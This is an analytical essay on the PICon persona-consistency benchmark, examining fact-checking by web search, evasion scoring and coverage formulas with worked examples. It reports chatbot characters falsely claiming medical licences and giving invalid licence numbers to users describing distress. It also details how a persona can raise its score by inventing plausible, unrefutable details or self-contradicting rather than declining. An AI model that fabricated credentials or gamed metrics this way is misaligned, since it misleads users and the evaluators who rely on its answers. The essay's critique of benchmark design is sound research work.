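In Kim and colleagues' tests, one persona mentioned a company called East Town Heritage Tours. When the questioner demanded the company's official website, the persona gave an address formed from the company's name. The search found the domain was "not registered or indexed", so the claim counted as refuted.

A working web address has to be in the domain registry, so if an address is missing from it, the persona almost certainly made the address up or the site no longer exists. Absence from a search engine's index is much weaker evidence, because search engines omit many real sites.

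The same distinction applies to degrees. Another persona claimed a master's in "Management, Science, and Technology" from the University of Pittsburgh's business school, and the verdict was that the school offers no such programme. Universities list only the degrees they offer, so refuting the claim depends on assuming that the list is complete. The judge's prompt forbids assumptions beyond what the search result states. Taken literally, that rule would make Dana's degree "not enough information" as well, and PICon would miss an error it was built to catch.

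How much an empty search should count depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the claim were true. Let a be the probability, before searching, that the thing exists, and s the chance that the search would find it if it did. If the search never mistakes something else for it, the probability that it exists after an empty search is

a(1 − s) / (a(1 − s) + 1 − a)

Suppose a is 0.5. A search would find almost any real university, so with s at 0.99, finding nothing lowers the probability to 1%. For a local bus route that appears on few web pages, s might be 0.2, and finding nothing lowers the probability only to 44%. Marlow's Diner is between the two. Most restaurants in an American city have reviews or a map listing, and at s = 0.9 the probability would be 9%.

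PICon gives the same verdict to the bus route and the diner. Kim and colleagues accept that thin web coverage reduces the number of claims they can evaluate, but they argue that it "does not bias the verdicts on claims that are evaluated". That may be true of the individual verdicts, but the score is still biased. Invented places are more likely than real ones to have no trace online, so false claims go unevaluated more often than true ones. A persona that invents small local businesses will therefore look more accurate than one that invents universities.

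The opposite rule, counting a source as a hallucination if it can't be identified, can reject correct citations. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to test whether models support their factual statements with real sources, with an exception for when a technical fault blocked access. The rule is reasonable for court decisions and research papers, which nearly always leave a record, and a model that cites a source can fairly be expected to show that it exists. But the study's judge found a real federal appeals opinion online and still rejected a correct citation to it because it could not confirm the volume and page number. In a check of 100 legal claims, missing search evidence was the most common reason for the judge's mistakes about whether a source existed.

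Persona tests could use a fourth verdict, "expected but not found", for claims where a search finds nothing but a search for a comparable real thing would nearly always succeed. Researchers could estimate that success rate by searching for known schools, restaurants and bus routes in the same city.

### Snippets and full pages

Even when a relevant page exists, the checker may not retrieve the part that matters. SAFE, a 2024 system that extracts and verifies claims, relies on the short snippets that Google displays under each result. Fan and colleagues built a judge that opens the pages, including PDFs. It can search up to five times per claim and stops when it has enough evidence. It then selects about 1,500 words of the most relevant text and judges separately whether the cited source exists and whether that source supports what the model attributed to it.

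Two annotators checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often each automatic judge agreed with the annotators' consensus, and how often the annotators agreed with each other.

| Comparison | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Full-text judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
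| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The full-text judge's lead over SAFE on the second question is about seven claims. Fan and colleagues examined the cases that it got right and SAFE got wrong. They attribute half to missing context and the rest to differences in how strictly the judges treated wording. Reading whole pages probably helps, but this sample is too small to tell how much. PICon's published code can also open pages and find passages by keyword, so it is not limited to snippets.

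The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and coding. A second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The table gives results for two of the strongest models from late 2025. The overall rate averages the share of hallucinated claims in law, research and medical guidelines and the share of faulty answers in coding. The last two columns cover research questions only.

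| Model | Overall hallucination rate | Source fails the check | Content fails the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with web search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |

The questions were deliberately hard, so these rates don't predict how often a persona will be wrong about its home town. The difference between the last two columns is more relevant, because many of PICon's claims are only that a named thing exists. Models named real sources far more often than they described them correctly, so they are less likely to get such claims wrong.

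In a further experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about things that don't exist and others about real but obscure things, such as paintings by little-known artists. The models often declined to answer when the subject was fictitious, but they tended to guess when it was real and obscure. Chained questioning involves similar details, such as the street a school is on or the nearest transit stop, which suggests that personas will make mistakes there too. These details also have the least evidence on the web, so the errors that personas are most likely to make may be the hardest to refute.

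### Whether errors grow during a conversation

In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose over the three turns of a conversation. Fan and colleagues think this is because models build on their own earlier mistakes. Depending on the model, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer to a research question reappeared later. In coding the rate fell, apparently because the conversations moved from broad requests to narrow ones, which gave the models less opportunity to make things up.

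Kim and colleagues found no systematic relationship between session length and external consistency. This may be partly because PICon counts each fact only once, so later mentions of Dana's non-existent degree would not add to the number of refuted claims. A benchmark that counts every repetition will show a rise in refuted claims where PICon does not, even if the model behaves the same way in both.

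### Evidence that changes with time and place

Search results change as sites appear, disappear and change rank, so the same claim can receive different verdicts in two runs. Kim and colleagues accept this as a drawback of checking claims against the current world, and suggest adding stable sources such as saved copies of Wikipedia. Publishing the evidence behind each verdict would also help, because other researchers could then run a new judge on the same pages and know that any difference in the scores came from the judge rather than the search.

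Current pages can also be the wrong evidence for claims about the past. A fair check of Dana's 2001 degree would need an old course catalogue or an archived copy of the university's website.

A less visible problem is that an English search could miss a school altogether because of where it is. A high school in Pittsburgh has an English-language website, news coverage and entries in several directories, while a school in a small Korean town may have plenty of pages in Korean and almost none in English. The Korean school's name may also have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, like the common name Jungang, which is also written Joongang and Chung-Ang.

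PICon's lenient rule protects a truthful Korean participant in this situation, because a school missing from the web evidence leads to "not enough information", but it equally protects a persona that made the school up. Under a strict rule, the participant would lose points for living somewhere that English-language websites rarely mention, and neither rule makes scores comparable between countries.

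This affects the published comparison, since many of the human participants were Korean and the Nemotron personas come from seven national datasets. Kim and colleagues spread their ten Nemotron personas across those datasets to limit regional bias, but this only averages the countries together. Researchers could instead search in both the local language and English, and report how many claims from each country lacked enough information for a verdict.

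### Official registers

A register avoids much of this uncertainty because it is meant to be complete. If a name is missing from a complete list of licensed doctors, accredited universities or registered companies, that is evidence against the claim. PICon already does something similar for addresses, which its code can check with Google's geocoding service.

The clearest example of using a register to disprove a persona's claim comes from a lawsuit. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes an investigator's conversation with "Emilie", a Character.ai character presented as a doctor of psychiatry. After the investigator said he felt sad, empty and tired, Emilie offered to assess him and said she had studied at Imperial College London and was registered with the British medical regulator. When asked about Pennsylvania,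 she claimed to be licensed there too and gave a licence number. According to the department, which includes the state's medical board, no valid medical licence has that number.

Other services produced similar answers. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that the news outlet Spotlight PA described symptoms to characters posing as doctors on ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence, and all five gave false licence numbers.

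Finding a persona's licence number in the register isn't enough to verify the persona's claim, because the number may belong to someone else. According to a WNEP headline quoted on a Commonwealth of Pennsylvania press page, a chatbot gave the television station's reporters a real doctor's licence number. A check would also have to compare the name on the licence with the persona's name.

PICon would probably have found nothing wrong with Emilie's statements, because Imperial College London and the British regulator exist and PICon does not look up individual licence numbers. Skipping that lookup is defensible for an invented research participant, since any licence number given by a doctor who doesn't exist must be false or somebody else's. But it would be a poor choice when testing a chatbot that people might consult about their health.

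## Evasive answers

A persona that says little can have a very high non-contradiction rate because it has few chances to contradict itself. The Twin-2K-500 personas, whose profiles consist of real people's survey answers, gave substantive answers to only 38% of the questions. Their non-contradiction rate was 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the human participants.

### How evasion enters the score

To deal with this, Kim and colleagues measure cooperativeness, the share of turns in which the persona gives a substantive answer:

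S_coop = (turns with a substantive answer) / T

where T is the number of turns. The internal consistency score is the harmonic mean of cooperativeness and the non-contradiction rate, S_nc:

IC = 2 · S_coop · S_nc / (S_coop + S_nc)

Dana gave substantive answers to five of her six questions, so her cooperativeness is 5/6, or about 0.83. Combined with her non-contradiction rate of 0.8, this gives an internal consistency score of about 0.82. If she had declined all six questions, her cooperativeness would be 0, her non-contradiction rate would be undefined, and the only sensible overall score would be 0.

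With the harmonic mean, a persona that evades many questions cannot get a high score just by avoiding errors in the answers it does give. For the Twin-2K-500 group, the ordinary average of 0.98 and 0.38 is 0.68, while the harmonic mean is 0.55. The published score is slightly lower, at 0.53, because Kim and colleagues calculate the harmonic mean for each persona and then average the results, so the personas that answered least lower the group's score.

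Missing answers lower a persona's cooperativeness score, but the non-contradiction rate still overstates the consistency of evasive personas. The average human participant answers 86% of fifty questions, giving 43 substantive answers, which form 903 pairs. A Twin-2K-500 persona gives about 19, which form 171 pairs. The person has about three conflicts, or one per 300 pairs, while the persona has one conflict in about 170 pairs. Measured per pair, the personas look less consistent than people, not more. These are rough figures from group averages, and one conflict more or less per session would change the comparison.

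Evasion also shortens the questioning. PICon's questioner changes the subject after two "I don't know" replies, so a persona that declines to answer early in a chain avoids the later questions. Its answers to those would be the most likely to conflict with something it has made up.

### Kinds of non-answer

A persona can evade a question by refusing to answer, claiming ignorance, being vague, changing the subject or saying something irrelevant. These evasions have different causes. A refusal to name its employer may be realistic, while a string of irrelevant replies suggests that the model is not following the conversation.

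Research on politicians offers a more detailed classification. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to classify answers from interviews with four US presidents. The scheme has nine labels in three groups. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams, lists them all. The table applies the scheme to invented replies to the question "Name the high school where you teach chemistry."

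| Group | Label | Possible reply from Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "I teach at Larkfield High." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "My staff badge says Larkfield High." |
| Ambivalent | Partial answer | "Larkfield something." |
| Ambivalent | General | "One of the public schools." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | "The school matters less than the students, and mine are wonderful." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | "Chemistry has always fascinated me." |
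| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | "I'd rather not say." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | "I don't know what it's called." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | "Do you mean my current school?" |

PICon has only two categories, cooperative and not, and ambivalent answers fit neither. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes an ambivalent answer as one that allows several interpretations. This includes both Dana's implicit reply about her staff badge, which gives the school's name, and her dodge about loving chemistry, which gives no information about the school. A judge that treated all ambivalent answers as evasive would be too harsh on the first reply, and one that accepted them all would give her credit for the second.

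The scheme was also designed for speakers who avoid questions on purpose. The irrelevant replies of OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM would probably count as evasive, but nothing suggests that they were deliberate. The developers need to fix how these models follow a conversation, and a longer profile would not do that.

### How hard the labels are to apply

The competition scored each system by its macro-F1 across the labels. The best system scored 0.89 on the three groups and 0.68 on the nine labels, where the median was about 0.52. Most teams matched or beat the organizers' best baseline on the three groups, but on the nine labels the winning team tied it and every other team scored lower.

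Even these scores are somewhat generous, because a prediction counted as correct if it matched any annotator's label. People also disagree with each other about the kinds of cases the software gets wrong. Thomas and colleagues' annotators agreed nearly perfectly when telling clear replies from clear non-replies (kappa 0.97), but less when telling clear replies from ambivalent ones (0.71) or general labels from implicit ones (0.43). *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), from a team that came eighth on the three groups, also found that its main difficulty was telling ambivalent answers from clear ones.

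Cooperativeness scores should therefore be fairly reliable when a persona refuses outright and less reliable when it is vague. In the competition's training data, 59% of the presidents' answers were ambivalent and only 10% were clear non-replies. Questions to personas, such as "Name the street", leave less room for ambiguity than questions about foreign policy. But if even a fifth of a persona's answers were borderline, a lenient judge and a strict one could give it cooperativeness scores that differ by 0.2.

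The winning team first classified answers by the nine labels and then converted those labels into the three groups. Four of the top seven systems at classifying answers into the three groups worked this way. Thomas and colleagues conclude that using the nine labels helps a model choose the right group, although the winning system also differed from the others in its prompts. PICon's judge could likewise label the type of each answer before deciding whether the answer is cooperative. Developers could also use the labels to see why a persona scored badly.

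### What PICon counts as an answer

It is hard to tell exactly how PICon decides whether an answer is evasive. The paper defines a cooperative answer as a substantive one and gives "I don't know" and "I'd rather not say" as examples of evasion. Similarly, according to the project page, the judge flags evasive or non-substantive responses. However, in an early version of the PICon software, the measure is called "Internal Responsiveness" and defined as the "relevance of answers to questions". In a later version, it is renamed "Cooperativeness" and has the paper's definition.

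Relevance and substance are separate properties of an answer. "I'd rather not say" is relevant to a question about Dana's school but has no substance, while "I was born in 1984" has substance but is irrelevant. Counting Dana's one refusal as responsive would raise her cooperativeness from 0.83 to 1 and her internal consistency score from 0.82 to 0.89.

The new name may only correct a careless description. The early version also describes internal consistency as agreement between repeated answers, which is retest consistency. The judge's published prompts don't show whether it does, because they include instructions for finding contradictions, checking claims against evidence and comparing repeated answers, but none for deciding whether an answer is cooperative. The software keeps its prompts in separate files, which may well contain such a rule.

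This gap is surprising because cooperativeness accounts for most of the difference in internal consistency between people and several persona groups. Kim and colleagues also do not separately report how well the judge's cooperativeness decisions agree with those of human annotators. If they published the rule with a few dozen labelled borderline answers, other researchers could check it.

### When the profile has no answer

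PICon's questioner asks for details that few profiles contain, such as the name of a manager, a thesis supervisor or a pastor.

Suppose Dana's profile says only that she is a 42-year-old chemistry teacher in Pittsburgh, and the questioner asks for her department head's name. She can invent a name, which she then has to remember and keep consistent with everything else she says, or she can decline to answer and be less cooperative. Saying that her profile doesn't specify a name would be the most accurate answer, but the questioner would treat it as a sign of fabrication.

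Even a long profile can leave out such details. A survey about attitudes and habits, like the one behind the Twin-2K-500 profiles, is unlikely to record a manager's name. The Human Simulacra personas, which retrieve passages from a written life story, gave substantive answers to 74% of the questions. Both groups used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the gap between 38% and 74% must come mainly from the profiles, the instructions and the retrieval system. The size of the gap is uncertain because each group had only ten personas and results varied widely within both.

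The scoring strongly favours inventing an answer over evading the question. The table shows how the score changes when a persona with figures like those of the Twin-2K-500 group (19 substantive answers out of 50, and one conflict) handles one of its unanswered questions differently.

| What the persona does | S_coop | S_nc | IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines, as before | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.548 |
| Invents an answer that contradicts an earlier one | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.565 |
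| Invents an answer that fits | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.568 |

A persona can score higher by contradicting itself than by saying "I don't know". In a long session, replacing a non-answer with an invented answer raises the expected score if the chance of a conflict is below about (S_nc / S_coop)², where S_nc is the non-contradiction rate and S_coop is cooperativeness. When cooperativeness is lower than the non-contradiction rate, this limit is above 1, so even an invented answer that is certain to conflict raises the score. Cooperativeness was the lower of the two for the average human participant and for all seven persona groups in the first version of Kim and colleagues' paper.

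The advantage disappears once a persona answers nearly everything. If Dana had replaced her one refusal with a contradictory answer, her score would have fallen from 0.82 to 0.75. An invented answer can also lower the score later, since the judge may flag further answers that repeat the conflict. Still, an evasive persona can raise its score much more by answering than by avoiding contradictions, which is odd for a measure of internal consistency.

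The best strategy for scoring well is to invent details that fit together and that no search can refute. "My head of department is John Miller" counts as a substantive answer, conflicts with nothing and is very unlikely to fail the fact-check. Inventing a school with a distinctive name is riskier, because the evidence may show that no such school exists. A persona can therefore score better on PICon by choosing its inventions carefully, whether or not anyone designed the persona to do so.

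### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that language models guess partly because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under those rules, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who train and select models for high benchmark scores will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

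OpenAI, where Kalai works, illustrated this with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One model, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer, and was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time. GPT-5 thinking mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. But if each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5 thinking mini scores −4.

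Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

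Some later benchmarks also penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged when the model abstains. Only three models in the first round of testing scored above zero, so the rest gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

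A persona test could use the same idea by awarding one point for each substantive answer that passes the checks, giving nothing for a non-answer, and deducting k points for an answer that conflicts with an earlier one or that the evidence refutes. Inventing a detail would then raise the expected score only if its chance of failing the checks was below 1/(1 + k), or 25% when k is 3. An answer certain to contradict an earlier one would never score higher than a non-answer, as it can under PICon's formula.

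But the penalty for wrong answers would not discourage the inventions that are hardest to refute. A guess on a SimpleQA question can be wrong because the question has a correct answer. Dana does not exist, so her head of department has no correct name. As long as she keeps calling him John Miller and no evidence refutes the name, the penalty never applies.

### Whether a persona should invent

That may be the right result for an invented persona. Researchers who use one in place of a human participant need it to supply data. A real teacher knows who her head of department is, so "I don't know" would be implausible coming from Dana, even though it would be accurate about her profile. Kim and colleagues similarly defend their external score by arguing that a persona with no concrete facts to offer is of little use as a stand-in. Human participants answered 86% of the questions on average, which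 shows that the questions are not unreasonable.

Thomas and colleagues cite research by Peter Bull, who found that politicians gave explicit replies to 39% to 46% of questions in televised interviews, while non-politicians did so for 70% to 89%. PICon's human participants fall within the range for non-politicians. The Twin-2K-500 personas, at 38%, answered about as often as politicians, although the definitions differ, so the match is only approximate.

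The argument for inventing details is much weaker when a persona imitates a real individual. If a digital twin makes up a manager, it makes a false claim about a real person, and a researcher could mistake that claim for data. Declining to answer is better in this case, but PICon penalizes it. The same applies to a simulated patient whose case notes don't mention a drug allergy. Inventing an allergy could lead the student to the wrong treatment, while "not that I know of" would be realistic and harmless.

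How much a persona should invent therefore depends on its use. A single cooperativeness score always treats more answers as better, which suits a simulated survey participant more than it suits a twin.

### Fairer ways to score non-answers

One option is to compare a persona with people instead of with a perfect score. A persona that answered every question and contradicted itself as often as the human participants would have an internal consistency score of 0.97, well above the human average of 0.90. But people don't remember every street name and course code, so a persona that answers everything is less like a person. Dividing cooperativeness by the human rate of 0.86 and capping the result at 1 would remove the reward for exceeding that rate. The standard deviation among people was 0.07, so accepting a range would make more sense than aiming for exactly 0.86.

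A persona might match the overall human answer rate in an unrealistic way, by declining easy questions and inventing answers to hard ones. Nearly everyone can state their year of birth, for example, while far fewer could name the nearest transit stop. To detect this, researchers would need to compare answer rates for each type of question, which requires more human data than 63 sessions of mostly different questions can provide.

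The human rate also depends on the conditions. Kim and colleagues told both people and personas to answer sincerely, but the people could skip questions that made them uncomfortable. They also knew in advance what kind of questions to expect, and each received $30. Kim and colleagues report only the total for people's non-answers, so it is not known how many came from privacy concerns, forgetting or misunderstood questions.

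Another option is to score warranted ignorance separately. A person who cannot give the exact date of a thesis defence fifteen years ago is behaving normally, whereas one who doesn't know the name of their own employer is not. If w is the number of non-answers that a real person in the same position might well have given, cooperativeness could become

S_coop = (turns with a substantive answer) / (T − w)

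If Dana had said "I don't know" when asked for the room number of her first chemistry class, that turn would be excluded from her cooperativeness score, which would be 5/5. For fairness, the turn should also be excluded from her non-contradiction rate, which would fall from 0.8 to 0.75. Her internal consistency score would then be 0.86 instead of 0.82.

It is hard to decide when a persona's ignorance is warranted. A model could judge this, but it would need clear rules, and Thomas and colleagues report that simple classifiers often confuse claimed ignorance with refusal. Human answers would be a better guide. If a third of human participants could not name their nearest transit stop, it would be reasonable to excuse a persona that couldn't either. A persona could still claim ignorance every time the rule allowed it, so researchers should also report the number of excused answers.

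The questioner can also repeat an unanswered question later in different words. Kim and colleagues leave better handling of evasion to future work, but they already prompt the questioner to return to old claims in this way. If Dana declines to name her school but later names it when describing her commute, she was only reluctant. If she declines however the question is worded, her profile probably lacks the information and the model won't invent it.

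PICon's scoring makes little use of this difference. It counts each turn separately, so a refusal lowers cooperativeness just as much when the persona later answers in full. Scoring each topic by whether the persona eventually supplied the detail would avoid penalizing late answers. It would also reveal when a persona says it doesn't know something, such as its manager's name, and then gives it without hesitation ten questions later. This suspicious pattern could easily pass as consistent because the contradiction judge is lenient towards ignorance.

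## Coverage and the external consistency score

If a persona never names a school, a firm or a street, a fact-checker has nothing to refute. The Twin-2K-500 personas had a non-refutation rate of 1.00, compared with 0.95 for people, but only 16% of their answers contained anything that PICon could search for. A low error rate means little unless we also know how much could be checked.

Researchers who study models that may decline to answer have the same problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%, but the second also gives about fifteen times as many correct answers. The first may simply be more cautious, since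 the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of. A model can lower its error rate over all questions by withholding answers at random. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a model that always abstains has no defined error rate among its answers.

This happens with real models too. One training method that Amatya and colleagues tested taught a model to give one-word answers. When asked for biographies, the model averaged 0.6 checkable claims per answer, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model, and it had the highest precision of the six models. On a second set of requests, most of its answers contained no claims at all. Its precision there was 0.10 when the researchers counted those answers as zero and 0.78 when they left them out.

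### The formula, worked for Dana

PICon leaves answers without claims out of the error rate and lets them lower a separate number, coverage:

c = (turns with at least one claim to search for) / T

where T is the number of turns. For each turn with at least one confirmed claim (one where the persona agreed that the search had found what it meant), the non-refutation rate is

p_t = 1 − (refuted claims in the turn) / (confirmed claims in the turn)

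The persona's overall rate, p, is the average of p_t over these turns. The external consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two numbers:

EC = 2pc / (p + c)

Three of Dana's six answers contain a searchable claim, so her coverage is 3/6, or 0.5. Suppose that she confirms every search result.

- A2 has one claim, that Pittsburgh is real, and the evidence supports it. The rate is 1.
- A4 has two claims. The university is real, but it offers no degree in Chemical Pedagogy, so the rate is 0.5.
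- A5 has one claim, that Marlow's Diner exists, and the search found nothing relevant. By the formula, the rate is 1.

The average is 0.83, which gives an EC of 0.63.

### What to do with undecided claims

The diner's rate depends on how undecided claims are treated. Kim and colleagues exclude them in their text but keep them in the denominator of their formula. Excluding them leaves A5 with no claims, so it drops out of the average. VeriScore, which Amatya and colleagues used, instead gives unsupported claims the same label as false ones.

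| Treatment of the diner | p | EC |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as not refuted (PICon's formula) | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Left out (PICon's text) | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Counts as false (VeriScore's rule) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The difference between text and formula can be larger than this. If a persona makes one claim in each answer, and the evidence supports 40% of the claims, refutes 10% and leaves 50% undecided, the formula gives a p of 0.90 and the text gives 0.80. The text never gives the higher figure, because leaving out undecided claims cannot reduce the share that are refuted.

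The published scores probably follow the formula. Kim and colleagues justify excluding undecided claims by saying that consistency requires only that the evidence doesn't refute a claim. That is a reason to count undecided claims as consistent, so "excluded" may just mean that they don't count as refuted. The documentation of their code also defines the rate as the share of claims "not refuted by web evidence".

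VeriScore's rule rejects many claims that do have support. In a check of 300 claims by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, counting cases where both human annotators agreed. The rule also makes the score depend heavily on the source of evidence. When the researchers checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about twenty percentage points for the models that wrote at length.

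### How coverage dominates the score

With no errors, p is 1 and EC equals 2c/(1 + c). The human participants had a coverage of 0.51, so even perfect accuracy would have given them an EC of only 0.68. The table shows how the score changes when people and the Character.ai personas swap one of their two numbers. The scores in the swapped rows are approximate because they come from group averages.

| Case | p | c | EC |
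|---|---|---|---|
| People, as measured | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| People, with no errors | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Character.ai's accuracy at human coverage | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Character.ai, as measured | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Human accuracy at Character.ai's coverage | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

At human coverage, lowering p from 1.00 to 0.79 reduces EC by only 0.06. The evidence refuted the Character.ai personas' claims about four times as often as people's, yet the personas have the higher external consistency score. Their score would still have matched people's if the evidence had refuted a third of the personas' claims.

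The harmonic mean is more sensitive to the smaller of its two numbers. A small rise in coverage (c) increases the score (p/c)² times as much as an equal rise in the non-refutation rate (p). That ratio is about 3.5 for the human participants and 39 for the Twin-2K-500 personas. The personas' developers could therefore hardly improve the score except by getting them to name more things.

### When a false claim raises the score

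Suppose Dana names a school that does not exist instead of declining to answer the last question, and the evidence refutes her answer. Her coverage rises from 3/6 to 4/6 and her non-refutation rate falls from 0.83 to 0.63, but her EC rises from 0.63 to 0.65.

If the persona confirms all its claims, adding a false claim to an answer that had no claims raises EC whenever the old p is higher than the new c. Judging by their averages, people and every persona group in the first version of the paper met this condition. A typical Twin-2K-500 persona has about eight turns with searchable claims, none of them refuted, which gives an EC of about 0.28. If it added one false claim to each of twelve more answers, p, c and EC would all be 0.40.

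*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduces SimpleQA, describes a milder version of this fault. Its score is also a harmonic mean, taken of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues warn that this score can reward a model for guessing when it is only 50% sure. A wrong answer never raises the score, though, because both shares count only correct answers, whereas PICon's coverage counts a turn whether its claims are true or false.

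A small change would remove the fault. If coverage counted each turn only to the extent that its claims survived the check, it would become pc, and the score would be

2pc / (1 + c)

Dana would then have 0.56 before inventing the school and 0.50 after. People would score 0.64 and the Character.ai personas 0.63.

### What else moves coverage

Coverage depends on several things besides whether a persona is willing to give checkable facts.

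On their project page, Kim and colleagues suggest that Character.ai's personas scored highest because they imitate public figures with a large web presence. That presence doesn't raise coverage directly, since a turn counts once PICon has searched for a claim, whatever the search finds. More likely, the underlying model was trained on a great deal of text about these figures and can fill their answers with real books, universities and broadcasters, material it lacks for an invented chemistry teacher.

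Talkative personas also have an advantage in coverage. A turn counts if the answer contains at least one new, searchable name, and an answer with more names is more likely to contain one. If each name independently has a 50% chance of qualifying, expected coverage is 0.50 with one name per answer and 0.75 with two.

The questions also limit coverage. Eight of PICon's ten opening questions, such as those about year of birth and number of children, can be answered fully without naming anything. Someone who answers these eight briefly and names something new in each of the other 42 turns has a coverage of 0.84. Later questions about the position of a desk or the view from a window lower the limit further, and the persona cannot control whether the questioner asks them.

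PICon removes repeated claims, which lowers coverage but also means that a persona can raise its external consistency score by contradicting itself. If Dana names one school as her only employer and later names another, the second school is a new claim, so it can raise her coverage and therefore her score.

Some places have far more web pages about them than others. The extractor is supposed to pick only things that public web sources could verify, so it may skip a village shop but pick a similar one in Pittsburgh. If it does pick the village shop and the search finds nothing, coverage rises and the formula treats the claim as unrefuted. A lack of web pages can therefore raise or lower the score.

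### Turns, claims and verdicts

At least three different proportions could be called "coverage", and a coverage of 0.5 does not mean that PICon checked half of what Dana said.

| Share | Dana |
|---|---|
| Turns with a searchable claim (PICon's coverage) | 3 of 6, or 0.50 |
| Facts in her answers that PICon could search for | 4 of 11, or 0.36 |
| Searchable claims that received a clear verdict | 3 of 4, or 0.75 |

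The eleven facts are the four extracted claims plus seven details that PICon leaves out: her year of birth, her job, her age when she started university, her graduation, the year she graduated, her Saturday habit and the diner's location round the corner. Someone else might split the facts differently, which is one argument for counting turns.

The last share matters most for judging p, because it shows how much evidence the rate is based on. PICon's coverage doesn't reflect it, since a turn counts even if the persona later disowns the claim or the search is inconclusive. Consistent LLM had about nine searchable turns in fifty, but it disowned so many claims that probably only about three of those turns contributed to its perfect non-refutation rate.

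One could instead define coverage as the share of turns with at least one supported or refuted claim. Dana's coverage would then be 2/6. Leaving out undecided claims gives a p of 0.75, so her EC would be 0.46. This is lower than any PICon figure for her so far, but coverage and p would both refer to the same two turns.

### Whether coverage belongs in the score

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is low for everyone, including people, because the questions concern personal memories and experiences that are often impossible to look up. They still include it in the score because the questions are mostly about the persona's career, education and affiliations, and they think a persona that never gives a searchable fact is failing to answer them and is of little use as a stand-in.

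This is a good argument for measuring coverage, but a weaker one for including it in the external consistency score, defined as freedom from conflict with real-world facts. A persona that says little may be useless, but it doesn't conflict with those facts.

Including coverage also penalizes evasion twice, because evasive answers already lower the internal consistency score through cooperativeness. Across people and the seven persona groups in the first version of the paper, the correlation between coverage and cooperativeness is 0.89, so the two scores partly measure the same thing. The main exception is Character.ai, whose personas gave a searchable claim in as many turns as they gave a substantive answer (66% for both). People gave a searchable claim in 51% of turns and a substantive answer in 86%. Many honest, complete answers evidently contain nothing new to look up, and a persona that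 names something in almost every answer is not behaving more like a person.

### Other ways to score

The simplest alternative is to report p and c side by side. If one persona is higher on both, it is better. Otherwise, readers can decide which matters more for their purpose. For example, someone building a simulated participant for a shopping survey may not care about coverage at all. However, reporting two scores doesn't produce the single ranking that leaderboards need.

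Those who want a single number can change the weights. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, points out that the general form of this kind of score allows unequal weights, although most people use equal ones. He considers the measure unsuitable in most contexts anyway. With more than about two-thirds of the weight on p, people score higher than the Character.ai personas, so the published ranking depends on a choice of weights that Kim and colleagues do not defend.

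Another option is a fixed penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose. Wei and colleagues mention that this would give a single score without the loophole in their harmonic mean. For PICon, each turn with a confirmed claim could earn p_t points and lose k(1 − p_t), while other turns would earn nothing. With k = 1, people would average 0.46 points per turn and the Character.ai personas 0.38. People would score higher for any k above about a third. The penalty is somewhat arbitrary, as Wei and colleagues admit, but it makes explicit how much errors count.

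#### A lower bound for small samples

A persona with three claims, none of them refuted, has the same p as one with thirty. The Wilson lower bound separates them. It is the lowest true rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, usually at 95% confidence. When all n claims pass, it equals

n / (n + 3.84)

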